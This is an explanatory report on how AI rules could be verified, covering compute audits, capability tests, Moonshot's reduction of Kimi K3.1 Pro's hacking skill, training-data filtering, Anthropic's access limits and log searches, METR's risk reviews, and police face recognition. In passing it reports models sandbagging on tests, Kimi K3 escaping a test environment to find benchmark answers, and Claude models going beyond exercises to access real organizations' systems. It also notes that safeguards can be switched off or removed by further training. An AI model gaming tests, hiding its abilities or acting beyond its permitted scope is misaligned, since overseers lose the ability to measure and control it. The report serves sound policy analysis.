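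They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure assumes measures beyond the basic audit, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. It is a forecast for an untested system, so it is not comparable to Kimpson's measured error rates. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might actually be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

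Dean and Larsen worry particularly that a company's records could omit some of its compute and that capabilities research could be labeled as something else. Either could happen without an outright lie, because managers under a cap would tend to interpret doubtful cases in their own favor. To discourage this, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

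If a tenth of the compute in those projects had the wrong label, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent, chance of including at least one mislabeled project. The auditor would still have to recognize the wrong label from the project's description. If the auditor did so only one time in ten, the chance of catching at least one mislabeled project would fall to 26 percent. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real legal liability, for instance by putting the figures in companies' financial disclosures, so that chief executives and boards would have a reason to check the labels themselves.

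## Removing a capability from an AI model versus restricting its use

Checks inside a data center can at best establish that an approved model is running there, so somebody still has to decide what an approved model may be able to do. Rule C, which permits cyber defense but not attack, restricts how a model is used without removing its ability to attack. Governments could instead ban the ability itself, for example by requiring that no publicly available model can write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer. An inspector could then check compliance by testing the model, without monitoring its users.

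### What a test can prove

If a model breaks into a test computer, it has the skill, regardless of anyone's intentions. If it fails, it may still have the skill. The tester may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the developer may have trained it to refuse. The model may also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, much as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

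Evaluators can also miss a capability by chance. American and British government evaluators gave Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, access to a deliberately vulnerable network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If one in ten is its true success rate, evaluators who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing only failures.

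In general, if a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. An attacker who can afford more attempts than the tester has a large advantage:

| True success rate | Tester's 10 attempts all fail | Tester's 100 attempts all fail | Attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
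| 1% | 90% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 63% |

An attacker on a real network might set off an alarm long before the thousandth attempt, but someone writing an exploit at home can fail as often as they like.

A model's success on a test also needs checking, because it may not reflect the capability being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3 once escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Multiple-choice tests can also reward guessing based on the form of the answers. On one widely used test of biology knowledge, always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 percent. Exploits are easier to judge because the tester can run them and see whether they work.

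Some models do too well on a test for it to be very informative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

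Seeing a model complete a task can prove that it violates a ban on a skill, but no such test can prove that it complies. Governments could make the rule easier to apply by writing the test into it, for instance by banning the release of any model that solves more than half of a stated set of tasks. Inspectors could then check a model's score against the limit, though developers could aim just below it, as Nvidia did with its export chips.

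### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to one set of weights, and developers change weights often. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the model solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released fourteen weeks later, solved 81 percent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training.

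An inspector who had certified K3 in July would have learned very little about its successor and would have to repeat the tests for every new version. That is feasible for a few large developers but much harder once the weights are public, because thousands of people can make their own versions.

### What Moonshot took out

K3.1 Pro would have scored higher still if Moonshot had not tried to limit the model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of this effort. Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model, but it noticed that the ability rose steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

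Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
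| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

This is a rare and useful comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure. The removal worked, but only a little. It lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3 that the model would otherwise have made. The released model still solves four out of five tasks.

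Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of what any AI model can do in hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not promise to eliminate the skill. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have been available for at least three months. It also argues that downloadable models help defenders check old software that seldom gets a security review. Both points are reasonable, but a limit defined by what other models can do rises whenever those models improve.

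Outsiders can check part of this. Anyone with enough chips can download and test K3.1 Pro, an advantage over a closed model. They cannot test the version that scored 90.5 percent, because Moonshot did not release it. Maier also notes that nobody outside the company can check the comparison with closed models, since Moonshot made it on an internal test. A rule about released models would not stop Moonshot from keeping and using the stronger version.

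### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Controlled research on a different subject had better results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and left text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They built a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the total. A milder one had a small AI classifier read some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

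The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. The tests measured harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which can remove, sometimes unintentionally, safeguards that a developer added late. Existing safeguards of that kind usually failed within several hundred steps (adjustments of the model's weights). The filtered models substantially resisted the retraining through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text.

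That is a large improvement from 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The retraining took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. MIRI's draft agreement would require approval only for training above 10^22 operations, nearly 800 times as many. A government that wanted to restore a missing capability in a model this small could use much more training than the researchers did without coming near that threshold.

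The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer. A model can therefore pass a test and later fail it with the same weights if someone connects it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model adds less danger than it might seem, since a person could use the search engine directly. An inspector would still have to test the model together with its tools. None of the defenses in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

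Filtering worked much better for biology than for hacking, partly because Moonshot was adding to a model it had already trained, while O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch. The more important reason is probably that O'Brien and colleagues were removing facts. A model can't easily deduce the properties of a virus it has never read about, but one that is very good at programming can work out a good deal about how programs fail. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of this year's concern about AI hacking, on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Removing the skill completely might require making the model a worse programmer, which few customers would want.

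Filtering could also make a use restriction easier to run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave the dangerous knowledge out of its model's training data, store it in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. Inspectors could then examine the database and a list of who had opened it. This approach suits virology better than hacking, for the same reason that filtering does.

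### Keeping the skill and choosing the users

Anthropic chose to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the company warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It gave the model to selected partners "to find and fix vulnerabilities" in a program called Project Glasswing. About 50 organizations took part at first and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes adding about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries and requiring each organization to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

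The program combines two rules that need different checks. The first limits who may use the model, and an auditor could check it by comparing the approved list with the accounts that have logged in, though stolen passwords and disloyal employees would still be a problem. The second limits the purpose to finding and fixing flaws, and an auditor couldn't tell from the list of accounts whether users had followed it.

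For the general public, Anthropic instead launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Later versions work similarly. The mythos.one user guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or sends them to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

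An outside inspector can test this arrangement without access to Anthropic's computers by opening an ordinary account and sending requests that the safeguards should catch. If 5 of 200 got through, the rough error rate would be 2.5 percent. The inspector could also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate requests from security engineers.

But the test covers only that account on that day. The safeguards are separate from the model, so the company can switch them off for a chosen customer. Anthropic did this for a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its report *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people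 and organizations. Vetting would not have prevented this, because the user was a government institute with a lawful purpose. Attestation could show that an approved model was running, but it would have to cover the safeguards as well to be useful here.

No such layer protects a model that anyone can download. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, which can forbid uses but provides no way to detect them, because the company does not see the logs of copies running on other people's machines. The model's built-in safeguards also offered little protection. British and American evaluators found that it assisted with exploits and offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For a downloadable model, outsiders can therefore check only a ban on the capability, not a restriction on its use, and they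 have to check it before the release.

### Who reads the logs

With a closed model, the developer can record what customers ask and what the model does. Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much a developer can learn from them and how easily a search can go wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a Claude model had reached the real internet. It found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned roughly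 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The prospect of an outside reader indirectly led to the discovery of an incident that the company's own search had missed, which is a good argument for outside readers. It also shows that an inspector who receives only the logs a company has chosen may miss things the company does not know about.

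This search was also easier than enforcing rule C would be. Because the models were not supposed to be online, a public internet address in a transcript was a reason to look closer. A customer's request carries no equivalent sign that it serves an attack, because defenders also write working exploits to prove to a software company that a flaw is real and urgent. Asking whether the customer owns the program does not help with widely used free software such as Linux, because anyone can lawfully have a copy.

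Inspectors could learn more by checking what happens after the request. Suppose a company's logs record 200 flaws that the model confirmed, and the company can show that it reported 185 of them to the people responsible for the software. It should be able to explain the other 15. Chemical weapons inspectors compare purchases with output in a similar way, but this check has a serious gap because a company can report a flaw and secretly exploit it before a fix is ready.

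The clearest evidence of an attack usually comes from the victim. If an attacked company kept good records, investigators could compare them with the developer's logs and perhaps find the request that produced the exploit. They would make this discovery after the harm had occurred, as with most of the findings in Syria and Ukraine.

### What METR could confirm

Governments that do not want to read the logs themselves could rely on an independent evaluator. METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed public example, although it mainly examined what the models might do on their own, not how customers might misuse them.

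METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

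For verification, an argument based on a model's limited capabilities is probably the strongest kind available today, because outsiders can test a model's skills more easily than its intentions or a company's monitoring. But it stops holding as models improve, and the K3 example suggests that this can happen in less than four months.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), from October 15 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

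The first results of this fuller access came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions.

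Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar arrangement when their spectrometers report only whether a sample matches a listed chemical. That result is close to a yes or no, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. An American company chose to admit an American evaluator, so the Chinese government might not find the result very reassuring.

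### Live face recognition by police

Governments restrict their own use of AI too, and the European Union has written the most detailed rule. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. An example is a street camera linked to software that compares the faces of passersby with a watchlist. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for three purposes:

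- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder.

A country's police can use the exceptions only if the country has passed its own law allowing them. Otherwise the rule works as a complete ban, and a single live search violates it. Police who can use the exceptions need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also register the system in an EU database and notify two national regulators of each use.

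A camera looks the same whether or not anybody is using it to match faces, so an inspector has to check the records. The inspector can compare the system's log of searches with the list of approvals. Any live search without an approval is a violation whatever the officer intended, so the inspector doesn't have to establish the search's purpose. This method depends on a log that the police cannot quietly edit.

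The ban covers live searches and those with only a short delay, while looser rules apply to searching recordings afterward. The same camera and software can do either, so an inspector needs reliable timestamps to tell which rules apply. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a security service is unlikely to let a regulator confirm that its system qualifies.

Export controls that China proposed in October would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware but only restrict exports of AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. This division is sensible because defenders have much more use for tools that find vulnerabilities. Customs officers could look for products sold for either purpose, but they would find it harder to classify a general-purpose model that can do both.

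### Human control of military decisions

The US-China understanding on military operations that Bessent described does not appear in any written statement and has no verification procedure. Neither country has agreed to show the other anything, so there is nothing to inspect for compliance.

Even with a treaty text, evidence of compliance would be hard to get. A human order and an AI system's order can launch the same missile along the same path, so nobody could tell them apart by satellite. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint method could show that a command system requires a person's approval, but not that the person had thought about the decision. An officer who approved 120 targets in an hour would have had an average of 30 seconds for each. A log would reveal this, but no army is likely to show it to its main rival.

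A developer may struggle to set limits even when it sells to its own country's armed forces. Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department this year, and Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed the episode among its commercially costly decisions. Contract terms can be specific, and could forbid the military to use a model for mass surveillance of citizens, for instance, or to fire weapons without human approval.

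Whether the developer could check such terms depends mostly on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could keep logs and cut off a customer that broke the contract. If it runs on a classified military network, the developer might see nothing unless the contract gave cleared employees access. Even with that access, the developer would have difficulty recognizing surveillance. A request to summarize 10,000 phone records looks the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or local journalists, and the agency that collected them may be the only party that knows whose they are.
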